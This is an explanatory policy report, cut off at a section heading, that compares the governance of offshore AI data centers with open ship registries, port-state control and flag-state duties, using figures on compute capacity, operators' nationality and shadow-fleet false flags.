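# Flags of convenience, port-state control and FATF listing as models for governing offshore AI computing

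## Why a data center abroad can escape the laws of its tenant's home country

In offshore AI computing, a company in one country uses computing power located in another. This computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) like those designed by the US company Nvidia. Training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of these chips, wired together in a building that draws megawatts of electricity. The company that uses the chips, the tenant, need not be near them, because it can send data and instructions and receive results over a network. Most of this is ordinary business, but it is hard for governments to oversee. The tenant's home state, where it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, cannot send an inspector to the building. The host state, where the building stands, may know little about the tenant and have little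 reason to ask.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put data center capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 2 in Latin America. So a little over a quarter of the total lies outside the two countries that lead in AI development.

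Shipping and banking have had similar arrangements for decades, and governments have developed tools to deal with them. Whether any of those tools would work for data centers depends first on who the parties are and which governments can give them orders.

### The parties to one data center

Several companies often share the work of running a data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, recognised this in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, its guide to a 2025 rule since largely rescinded. Different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the software and have access to the computing. An applicant that could not vouch for all of this itself had to tell BIS who the others were.

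In a hypothetical case, a Portuguese property company owns a building outside Lisbon, and a Japanese leasing company owns the 5,000 chips inside it. A British company runs the hardware, and its sales arm rents out the computing. The tenant, a South Korean developer, trains a model on the chips and sells access to it worldwide.

| Party | What it does | Country in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Owns the site and the building | Portugal |
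| Chip owner | Pays for the chips and can repossess them | Japan |
| Operator | Runs the hardware and can switch it off | United Kingdom |
| Cloud seller | Signs up the customer, issues the log-ins, sends the bill | United Kingdom |
| Tenant | Decides what the chips compute | South Korea |
| End user | Sends requests to the finished model | Anywhere |

The landowner in this example sees a rent payment. The operator sees how many chips a customer occupies and for how long, but may not know what the chips are used for. Only the tenant knows the whole purpose, and the tenant may have nobody in Portugal.

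Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, examined the papers that Nscale, a British operator, filed for its stock market listing. They include a $105 million loan agreement to finance 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Nscale's site in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement names the customer as Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a company in Singapore. The Financial Times reported that Spring is a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, that it accounted for nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales, and that the arrangement was legal. Neither the loan agreement nor the prospectus mentions ByteDance, so anyone relying on those two documents would have identified Singapore as the tenant's home state.

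### Who can give orders to whom

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction, the authority to apply its law to someone. Three matter most here. A state may govern what happens on its own soil (the territorial principle) and its own citizens and companies wherever they act (the nationality principle). It may also claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, which lawyers often treat as an extension of the territorial principle.

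A state's right to make rules for its companies abroad does not by itself include a right to enforce them there. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. A country can therefore forbid its companies to do something abroad and still have no right to send an officer there to check whether they comply.

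Suppose South Korea suspects that the developer in the example is training a model in breach of Korean law. It can summon the developer's directors, demand its records and fine it. It cannot enter the data center near Lisbon, so it has to rely on what the developer hands over or ask another government for help. The United Kingdom can order the British operator to produce its usage logs or cut off the developer's access. Only Portugal can send police into the building, seize the machines or shut off the power. But Portuguese officials would need the operator's records to find out which racks the developer is using, and those records may be in London.

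Jurisdiction based on a model's effects is the broadest kind and the hardest to enforce. Any country where the finished model does harm might assert authority over the developer, but the developer can ignore the order unless it has staff, assets or customers there. Orders from a jurisdiction with a large market are harder to ignore. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) gives the European Union as the example of a jurisdiction that has power over developers because they want to sell there.

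The same paper argues that states with compute on their territory are better placed to impose rules on it than states without. A country's laws are hard to enforce on computers in another country, which may contest them. The United States and China have nevertheless both passed laws that require their companies to hand over data on official request, wherever it is stored. Obeying such an order may break the law of the host country. Which government prevails then depends on which can hurt the company more, and on whether the two have an agreement.

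Chips provide another means of control. The United States attaches conditions to advanced chips of US design and claims the right to enforce them wherever the chips go abroad. The US rule of November 2026 is based on that claim.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

If the operator's government can order the operator, it matters where operators come from. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad attempt to find out. In mid-2024 the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They took data from the sources it found, not from its summaries. They recorded 26 facts about each project and reviewed by hand whatever a script had extracted from the sources. They ended with 775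 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it, which merges two of the parties in the table above.

| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
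| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies run a modest share of the projects by number but about half by money, a stand-in for computing capacity. Companies from the host country itself account for a small part of what could be traced. A government that pays for a data center at home in order to control it may therefore find that a foreign government can give orders to the company running it.

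Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim authority over. They take an outside estimate that 54% of capacity is on US soil and add 48% of the remainder, which gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%. They call this a rough approximation, and it is probably too high. The dataset includes few Chinese sites, because China publishes little about them, but the calculation applies the 48% to China too. Based on SemiAnalysis capacity figures for the end of 2026, the US share would be about 64%, still a majority, if US companies run nothing in China and 48% of the 31 gigawatts outside China and the United States.

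The main concern is the row for unidentified operators, which covers more than half of all projects and over a third of the investment. If all of those operators were American, the US share of investment outside the country would be 84% instead of 48%. The authors think their figure may understate the US role, partly because planned projects often have no announced operator yet. It could also overstate that role, because the researchers started from a list of well-known cloud companies, which are easier to trace and many of which are American. The search question probably also favoured projects that governments announce, and would have missed many commercial data centers that a local firm fills with rented chips.

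Data collection also stopped in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction. The dataset covers operators, owners, suppliers and funders, but not tenants. It would list Glomfjord as a foreign-operated site in Norway, without any indication that a ByteDance company was using the chips.

The study establishes that the operator's home government is a serious candidate for control. Operators could keep records of who uses the chips, check what AI companies say about their use, and cut off those that break the rules. The US government could require all of this now at sites with a US operator, though the host state might object. For other sites, it has the chip rules and diplomacy. Only the host state has direct authority over every site on its soil, whoever runs it.

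### The problem in both directions

Chinese developers rent computing abroad because US export controls keep the most advanced Nvidia chips out of mainland China. The controls mainly restricted shipments, so on the usual reading they did not cover a company that logged in to a chip in Malaysia. According to the Reuters report *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026), such renting, mostly in Southeast Asia, had become a "crucial workaround" for companies training leading models. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market for US chips.

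BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies evading chip controls through third countries. The reaction gives some idea of how much these companies relied on computing abroad. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI warned, according to AsiaOne, that losing overseas computing could stretch the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. The United States objects to these tenants but is neither their host nor their home state, and its only claim on them is through the chips.

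When US developers build abroad, the United States is the home state, and its concern is instead that they will depend too much on the host country. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build large AI data centers there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says developers are drawn abroad by energy, quick permits, subsidies and, in the Gulf, state investors. It also notes that a host government may have legal power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. A country that hosts much of a developer's capacity gains leverage, because moving out is slow and expensive. Developers also rely heavily on the host for physical protection. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East.

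According to Brookings, computers that answer users in real time work better near those users, but training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. A tenant that dislikes one host's rules for training can therefore look for another host.

Some countries host both US and Chinese tenants. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes US and Chinese technology giants each putting billions of dollars into data centers in Malaysia. Norway is a smaller example. Besides Glomfjord, Nscale took on a second Norwegian site, which it planned in 2025 for OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a joint venture would own the site and that Microsoft would rent part of the capacity. By May 2026, Nscale had signed a further agreement with Microsoft covering the campus (The Next Web, 2026). Washington and Beijing each have a claim on some of the companies,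 while Norway has territorial authority over both sites.

### When a host state is answerable

A state that has authority is not obliged to use it. A host state is answerable for its data centers' tenants if it knows what they do, can stop them, and would face consequences if it neither found out what they were doing nor stopped them.

The least a host can know about a tenant is the name on the contract, which at Glomfjord would have been Spring. To know whom it is dealing with, the host also needs to know the tenant's ultimate parent company and roughly how much compute the tenant uses. Finding out what the tenant uses it for is harder, and a host learns little by simply accepting the tenant's own description.

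A host government has considerable power to stop a tenant because its police can reach the building, but it may lack a practical way to use that power. Shutting off electricity to the whole site would also cut off every other customer there, and a government that depends on the operator's investment will hesitate to do it. The host needs a law that lets some authority order the operator to remove a single tenant, and staff who can tell whether the operator has obeyed.

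A penalty for the host state when it fails to supervise is the part of the test most likely to be missing. The host collects the investment and the taxes, while a misused model may harm people in other countries, so without outside pressure a host that neglects supervision loses little. For the test to be meaningful, the penalty must reach the state itself, follow from its own failure to supervise, and outweigh what it earns from that failure. A fine on the operator does not count unless the host suffers from it too. Penalising a host for tenants it could not identify or remove would be unfair and not very useful.

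### Three models from shipping and finance

An open registry lets shipowners with little or no other connection to a country sail under its flag, usually for a fee. Critics call this a flag of convenience. An open registry is the closest parallel to a state that earns money by hosting foreign tenants and is also supposed to supervise them.

Port-state control lets a country inspect and detain foreign ships that enter its ports. This gives other governments a check on ships whose flag state, the country where they are registered, does not police them.

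The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews how well countries apply them. It publishes lists of countries that fall short, to put pressure on their governments as well as their banks.

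## Open ship registries: how a state can sell its flag and supervise little

A ship on the high seas is outside every country's territory, so international law puts it under the law of its flag state. Some countries register only ships owned by their own citizens and companies, while open registries also accept foreign owners. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) traces open registries to the years after the Second World War, when Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted foreign owners with lower taxes and lighter rules.

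Open registries now dominate shipping. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, puts the world fleet at 2.5 billion deadweight tons at the start of 2026. Deadweight tons measure the weight that ships can carry.

| Largest registries | Million deadweight tons | Largest owners | Million deadweight tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | Greece | 397 |
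| Panama | 350 | China | 377 |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | Japan | 243 |

Liberia's registry holds about 18% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, Panama's 14% and the Marshall Islands' 13%. Singapore and Hong Kong bring the top five registries' share to 58%. Greek companies own the largest fleet, but only 789 ships sail under the Greek flag, compared with about 5,400 under Liberia's, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* by ISL, a German shipping research institute.

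Open registries hold more than half of the world's shipping tonnage but a smaller share of its ships, because they attract the big ships that carry most of the world's cargo. ISL puts the ten largest open registries at 55% of tonnage, and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, relying on UNCTAD's 2024 review, puts all open registries together at over 70%. By number of ships, their share is only about 30%, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF).

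### Registering a ship

A Greek company that buys a ten-year-old bulk carrier and wants the Liberian flag will probably begin by setting up another company. An OECD committee paper of 2003 found that almost every ship under a flag of convenience is registered to a shell company that exists to own that one ship, often with another company behind it. Like Spring (SG) at the Glomfjord data center, such a company supplies a name and an address without showing who is in control.

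The new company then applies to the registry, which Liberia has contracted out to a private US company, LISCR. LISCR's *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) gives its address as Dulles, Virginia. Nobody from the Greek company needs to travel to Liberia.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, advises registries in its *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026) to ask at this point for company papers, lists of directors and shareholders, passports, or information on who ultimately owns the ship. The wording seems to let a registry choose among these, so it might follow the guidelines and still not learn who is behind the shell company. The registry should also screen owners, managers and lenders against UN and national sanctions lists, before registration and regularly afterwards.

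Next, the registry checks the ship. Most merchant ships have an IMO number that they keep for life, even if their name or flag changes. The registry compares this number with its records and asks for a deletion certificate, which proves that the previous registry has removed the ship from its books. If the certificate is not ready, the registry can grant a provisional registration, provided the old registry confirms who owns the ship and that no one else has a claim on it.

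The owner pays a fee to register and then, typically, an annual tax based on the ship's size instead of its profits. The ITF's *Flags of Convenience* describes cheap registration and low or no taxes as the main attraction. The flag state earns more when it registers more tonnage, so it loses income if it expels a ship.

After a technical survey, the registry issues a certificate that the ship must carry. From then on, Liberian law governs the ship on the high seas. If bad maintenance injures a Filipino engineer there, Liberia's safety and labour rules apply and Liberia must investigate, although the people who decided how much to spend on maintenance are in Greece.

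The guidelines describe a careful registry, but IMO member states approved them in April 2026 as voluntary advice for registries.

### Private registries and private inspectors

Registry companies such as LISCR handle the paperwork. Classification societies, private organisations that check whether ships meet technical rules for hulls, machinery and equipment, do most of the technical inspection. A flag state can authorise a society to survey ships and issue safety certificates in its name. The shipowner usually chooses the society from those the flag state accepts, and pays it. In the Greek example, a US company would process the application and a classification society from, say, Norway would inspect the hull, both with Liberia's authority.

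The IMO guidelines allow a government to delegate work to registry companies and classification societies if it stays in charge. They recommend a formal contract that defines the registry company's tasks and reporting duties, and a programme with enough resources to monitor the classification societies. LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's registry, took part in the working group on the guidelines.

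States that delegate their registries to private companies have had very different results. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho considers the privately run registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands responsible. In 2018 Gabon authorised Intershipping Services, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, to run its registries. By 2024 Gabon's registry was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. The growth came from the shadow fleet, a large group of mostly old tankers that carry oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, often in breach of sanctions. The European Union and the United Kingdom sanctioned Intershipping in July 2025, apparently without changing how it operated. Comoros, another flag with links to the shadow fleet, withdrew its private operators' authority and had the government issue all certificates.

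A state with few inspectors can still run a competent registry if it hires good outside inspectors and keeps control of them. But a private operator can sell the flag to ships that no other registry wants, for as long as the government lets it.

### What the law requires of a flag state

Article 91 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Under Article 92, a ship may sail under only one flag and, with a few exceptions, is subject to that state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas. It may not change flag during a voyage unless it really changes owner or registry. If it uses two flags for convenience, other states may treat it as having no nationality.

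Article 94 contains the flag state's duties. The state must:

- exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters;
- keep a register of ships and apply its own law to each ship, its master and its crew;
- take measures on construction, seaworthiness, crewing, labour conditions and training, in line with generally accepted international rules;
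- have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at suitable intervals afterwards;
- hold an inquiry into serious accidents on the high seas.

A flag state that did all of this would know a good deal about its ships and be able to stop the bad ones. Those are two of the three things that make a host state answerable for its tenants. The third is a consequence for failing, and the convention is weak here because it sets no penalty for running a careless registry. Another state with clear grounds to think that a flag state has lost control of a ship may report the facts, and the flag state must then investigate and, if appropriate, act. A state that suffers harm may try to bring a legal claim.

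### Why the genuine link has little force

A rule that a ship must have a genuine link to its flag state might have filled this gap by letting other governments ignore flags that owners had simply bought. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, proposed something like this in its 1956 draft articles, which required a genuine link "for the purposes of recognition" of a ship's nationality by other states. Governments removed the wording about recognition at a conference in 1958 but kept the requirement of a link. The 1982 convention repeated the requirement without defining the link or saying what happens if there is none.

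The case that settled the meaning of the "genuine link" required between a ship and its flag state began in October 1997, when Guinea arrested a tanker, the *Saiga*, for refuelling fishing vessels off the Guinean coast. *ITLOS Flags its Intent* (2001) describes the ship as Cypriot-owned, Scottish-managed and Swiss-chartered. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Saint Vincent took Guinea to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or the operator and so could not carry out a flag state's duties.

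The tribunal rejected this argument in its 1999 judgment, *The M/V "Saiga" (No. 2) Case*. It held that the purpose of the genuine link is to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. The judges relied on the drafting history, which showed that governments had considered making the link a basis for recognition but dropped the idea. They also pointed to Article 94, under which a state that doubts a flag state's control can report the matter to the flag state itself.

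In *Separate Opinion of President Mensah*, Mensah (1999) concluded that the *Saiga*'s provisional registration had expired by the day of the arrest and that the ship was not entitled to fly the flag. Mensah, the tribunal's president, still voted with the majority.

With most of the world's tonnage under open flags, a ruling that gave the link more force could have put the nationality of much of the merchant fleet in doubt. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho adds that a link to the owner is a poor test of control, since Liberia and the Marshall Islands run respected registries for foreign-owned ships.

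Governments had already tried to define the link by treaty. In February 1986, a UN conference in Geneva adopted the Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships, which would have required the flag state or its nationals to take part in owning or crewing the ship. According to *Registration of Ships*, a summary by the world ports' association IAPH, a satisfactory part of the crew would have to be citizens or residents of the flag state. The company that owned the ship would have to be established or have its main place of business there, or at least keep a representative or manager there.

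These demands are modest, but they would have removed part of what an open registry sold. The convention needed 40 states with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage to enter into force. The United Nations treaty record lists 15 parties, so the convention is still not in force after four decades.

### The critics' list and the shipowners' reply

The ITF has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948. It mainly objects that shipowners can choose which country's law applies on board, and often choose a country with low standards and little capacity to enforce them (ITF, *Flags of Convenience*). The US Federal Maritime Commission raised a similar concern in May 2025, when it opened an inquiry into flagging practices and cited a "race to the bottom" in maritime regulation (MarineLink, 2025).

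A committee of seafarers' and dockers' unions decides which flags the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) lists as flags of convenience. Its basic criterion is whether the ships' real owners are from a different country than the flag, but it has also considered how well the state ratifies and enforces labour and safety conventions. The ITF's *Current registries listed as FOCs* names 48 flags, including Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta, the Bahamas, North Korea, and the international registers that France and Germany run alongside their ordinary ones. Singapore and Hong Kong are not on the list, though they are among UNCTAD's top five registries with Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands.

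The newest entries on the ITF's list, from November 2025, are Dominica, Gambia and Niue, a Pacific island state. The ITF's *New Flags of Convenience* breaks down Niue's 59 ships by the owner's country where the federation could confirm it. The figures add up to 31, so the federation could not confirm the owner's country for the other 28 ships, despite having inspectors and contacts in more than 125 ports.

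Besides publishing a list, the federation negotiates wages and working conditions directly with shipowners. Its agreements cover just over 47% of ships under flags of convenience. On the rest, crews without another union agreement depend on whatever the flag state chooses to enforce.

Shipowners defend the system by pointing to the ships' record. The International Chamber of Shipping, their trade association, sees nothing inherently unusual in an owner and a flag being in different countries, according to Maritime Cyprus' *ICS updates the Flag State Performance Table 2025/2026* (2026). But it accepts that owners should avoid flags that fail to meet their obligations, and publishes a yearly table to help them choose. The table scores flags on 19 criteria, including port inspection results, treaty ratification and attendance at IMO meetings. In the 2025–2026 edition, each of the ten largest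 flags by tonnage had at most one negative mark, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). Five of the ten are open registries, and all five are on the ITF's list.

Both assessments can be right, because they measure different things. Port inspectors can find cracked hulls, missing lifeboats and unpaid wages, and a flag whose ships often fail inspection will score badly. The results are therefore strong evidence that an open registry need not have unsafe ships. They do little to address the complaint about hidden owners, since a ship can pass every inspection while nobody in the flag state knows who controls it. A good score also does not show that a crew is well paid, only that inspectors found few breaches of the minimum rules.

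Lawyers once doubted that open registries could control their ships, because they thought a flag state needed consulates, ports and a navy to do so. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a small state can now do it with a few offices in shipping centres, good classification societies, help from other governments and the power to strike a ship off the register. A state with these means may still choose not to use them.

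### Why some registries raised their standards

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found that many open registries had raised their standards over time, though seldom to the level of the strictest traditional flags. DeSombre called this a race to the middle. One would expect registries that compete for shipowners by offering low costs to all end up with low standards, and DeSombre set out to explain why they had not.

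Outsiders put pressure on registries by penalizing ships with low standards. DeSombre describes several groups that created something like a club, which benefited ships that met its standards and excluded those that did not. Port authorities inspected ships from badly performing flags more often, which delayed the ships and cost their owners money. Dockworkers in the ITF's member unions could refuse to handle a ship whose owner had no agreement with the federation. In fisheries, governments closed their markets to fish from vessels whose flag states stayed outside conservation agreements. Shipowners who faced these penalties had reason to demand a better flag, and a registry that wanted to keep them had to improve.

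On this account, the pressure to supervise ships better reached Liberia through its registry's customers. A registry with a bad reputation stood to lose business, which penalized neglect in a way the law of the sea had not. No court or treaty body forced Liberia to improve its supervision.

The same reasoning suggests that the pressure will work only on owners who need access to well-run ports, respectable insurers and ordinary customers. The shadow fleet's tankers typically stay out of the internal waters of states that might inspect them, and some transfer their oil from ship to ship at sea. Their owners lose little by having a bad flag, and a registry that depends on these owners has little reason to improve.

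### Audits of flag states

The IMO also examines flag states directly, through audits of its member states that were voluntary at first and became mandatory in 2016. A team of auditors from other governments visits a country's maritime administration and compares its laws, staff and procedures with an agreed code. They check whether the state has written the IMO's conventions into its own law, whether it investigates accidents, and how it supervises the classification societies that act in its name. The state then draws up a plan to correct the failings they find.

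The scheme gives a government an outside review of its maritime administration, but the audits run on a cycle of about seven years, and a registry like Gabon's can change much faster than that. The auditors examine the administration and do not inspect its ships. The IMO cannot fine a state that does badly, suspend its registry or tell other countries to refuse its flag.

Outsiders also learn little from the audit results. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table* (2026) marks gaps in the audit column as neutral instead of negative because the public information on audits varies, so a shipowner comparing flags cannot tell much from a missing entry.

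An audit does have some commercial value, though here too the consequences of a flag state's performance come from ports. In the Paris MoU, a group of mostly European maritime authorities that coordinate inspections of foreign ships, a ship can count as low risk only if its flag state has undergone an IMO audit and has a good inspection record. According to the Paris MoU's *Flags meeting low risk criteria*, flags with fewer than 30 inspections in three years cannot qualify even after an audit.

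### When no state answers for a ship

Striking a ship off the register is a flag state's strongest penalty, but it also ends the state's authority over the ship, and the owner can then look for another flag. Several large open registries have removed or refused to register shadow-fleet tankers at the request of governments that impose sanctions. Many of these ships moved to smaller, less selective registries. Gambia's registry had no tankers in 2023 and more than 35 by early 2025. The ITF reports research showing that 99% of them were under sanctions or believed to be carrying sanctioned goods, though Gambia says it now vets its registry.

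Some ships fly a false flag, meaning that the state whose flag they show never registered them. The owner may forge a certificate or buy one from a fake registry, which can have a convincing website and staff who pose as officials. Some owners may not realise that the registry is fake, but others use a false certificate to keep trading when no genuine registry will accept the ship.

The IMO's database listed 110 falsely flagged ships in March 2023 and 223 in January 2025, according to the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List. The count had reached 529 by April 2026 and 587 by late November (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). Almost 40 countries have complained that someone was using their flag without permission. One of them, the landlocked Kyrgyz Republic, warned the IMO in August 2026 (The Maritime Executive, *Landlocked Central Asian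 Kyrgyz Republic Warns IMO of False Flag*).

The IMO adds ships to the list as it receives reports, so part of the rise may reflect more vigilant governments. The 587 ships are only about 0.5% of the world's 116,000 merchant vessels, but false flags are far more common in the shadow fleet, which carries sanctioned oil. In early 2026, Lloyd's List's *Flag states rush to flush out fake registries* estimated that falsely flagged ships made up at least 20%, by tonnage, of the shadow-fleet ships that had broadcast their position that year. The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes major reform of ship registration process* (2026) cites a Finnish research centre's count of 113 shadow-fleet ships that had used a false flag between January and September 2025. These ships had carried 11 million tonnes of oil worth $5.4 billion.

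On a ship like this, nobody performs the duties in Article 94. No government has surveyed the hull or will investigate an accident, and a sailor with unpaid wages has no flag state to complain to. Many such ships have no private inspector either, since 356 of the 529 ships on the April list had no classification society, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*. If one of them spills its oil, the coastal state may find that the ship's insurance is also false.

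A ship without a genuine flag also loses legal protection. Article 110 of the convention lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it has no nationality. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force used this power in the Arabian Sea to board the *Soufia 1*, a tanker under EU sanctions, and found from its documents that it was stateless. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that any state may enforce its own laws against such a ship. Other lawyers read Article 110 more narrowly, as a right to board and check papers, and say a state needs a further legal basis to seize the ship or its cargo. France and Britain called a meeting in Paris for 4 December to consider more boardings.

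The law thus gives other governments more power over a ship with no flag than over one whose flag state fails to supervise it. If a tanker has a valid registration from a state that knowingly shelters the shadow fleet, a foreign navy normally cannot interfere with it on the high seas. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes letting other states refuse to recognise the flag when the evidence clearly shows that the flag state is unwilling to control its ships. The ship would keep its nationality, but the flag state could no longer use its exclusive jurisdiction to keep others away. On this view, the *Saiga* tribunal confused whether a registration is valid with whether other states must respect it. The article acknowledges that unwillingness is hard to prove and that other governments may need to contact the flag state first.

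A data center cannot become stateless in this way, because it always stands on some country's territory. But foreign governments have even less access to it than to a ship under a bad flag, because it never enters their ports or the high seas. A tenant that gives the data center's operator a false identity is a closer parallel to a ship flying a false flag.

Russia is bringing tankers under its own flag. The Maritime Executive's *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet* reported in December 2026 that the government was speeding up registration to shield more ships with its flag. A tanker with genuine Russian papers has a nationality, so a European navy can no longer board it for being stateless.

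## What host states offer AI tenants, and how they supervise them

Writers have compared offshore AI with open ship registries both as a warning and as a recommendation. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expected companies to spread across several countries to avoid AI rules, as rich people do to avoid tax. In one imagined case, a firm wants to use misinformation to swing a neighbouring country's election, but its home country forbids this. So a holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from an Irish firm, runs it in a data center leased in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Nussbaum reasons that if shipowners can choose lenient laws for something as large and easy to track as a ship, software will be even harder to control.

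Human Progress' July 2025 essay *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* welcomes the same prospect. It describes Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and El Salvador as flags of convenience for AI start-ups. It argues that governments competing for companies will offer lower taxes and better rules, while a single strong regulator will tend to protect companies already in the market. The essay notes that the US share of the world's registered shipping capacity fell from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%, and suggests that licensing AI could drive it abroad in the same way.

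Both writers expect companies to choose a country largely for its taxes and rules. For data centers, the evidence so far suggests that electricity and chips matter more.

### Why companies build or rent in a particular country

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in each of ten countries, including the UAE but not Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. The model combines construction, equipment and electricity costs with taxes and revenue over twelve years. It values a US site at roughly $10 billion over its life and estimates how much different setbacks would reduce that value.

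| Change at a 100-megawatt US site | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | about $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Cheap land and labour make little difference, since most of the capital goes into computing equipment that costs about the same everywhere. A country that can connect a data center to power quickly therefore has an advantage that other countries would struggle to match with tax breaks. The researchers estimate that a large project typically takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany.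 They stress that these estimates are uncertain and that the ranking is more reliable than any single figure.

Chinese developers rent computing abroad mainly to get access to US chips, which the model takes for granted. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centers disclose their end users. These light rules may have helped attract tenants, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the chips.

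If speed matters this much, a host could probably ask more of its tenants without losing many of them. While a data center is under construction, the host can check who will use it without necessarily delaying the opening. Even a three-month delay would cost less than 2% of the site's value, by the model's estimate. A tenant with something to hide might still go elsewhere, but a host that wants to be accountable should accept that loss.

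### What the host earns

Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion (more than US$20 billion) of data center investment in the first half of 2026. Teoh reports that this was 43.9% of all the investment it approved, compared with 0.4%, or RM1.25 billion, in 2021. Some approved projects may never go ahead, and much of the money spent on the others will go abroad to pay for servers. Local companies still have a large stake. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL, for example, runs data centers as one of Nvidia's cloud partners.

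The Gulf states are planning much larger sites. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, more than three times Malaysia's current capacity. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a project for OpenAI and its partners. Scaling up the US estimate of $10 billion per 100 megawatts gives that gigawatt a rough value of $100 billion over its life, although most of this would go to the owners and not to the UAE government.

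An open registry sells paperwork and needs little more than extra office staff to take on more ships. A state that hosts data centers has to provide land and a large supply of electricity, often years in advance, and its banks and companies may have lent or borrowed heavily to build the site. If it expels a customer, the empty building and the debts remain, so it has more to lose than a registry does.

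### The building stays, but chips and tenants can leave

The main weakness of the comparison with shipping is that a ship can change its flag in days, while a data center cannot move, and a company that quarrels with its host would need years to build a replacement elsewhere. The host's police can also enter a data center at any time, whereas Liberia may have no officer within a thousand kilometres of a ship under its flag.

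Before a company builds a data centre, it can make several countries compete for the investment. Once it has built, it cannot easily move that investment, so the host can tighten the terms. The economist Raymond Vernon observed this shift in foreign-owned mines and oil fields and called it the obsolescing bargain. Brookings fears that hosts could gain this kind of leverage over US developers.

Chips and tenants can move much more easily than the building. Servers make up most of a site's cost, and their owner can truck them elsewhere. A tenant that rents over a network can copy its model and data to another operator's machines and continue its work there, if it finds free capacity. Threatening to close a site therefore puts heavy pressure on the landowner and the operator, less on the company that owns the chips, and least on the tenant, whose conduct is the reason for supervising the site.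 Removing a tenant, like striking a ship off a register, ends the host's authority over it but doesn't necessarily end its conduct.

### Foreign law inside a data center

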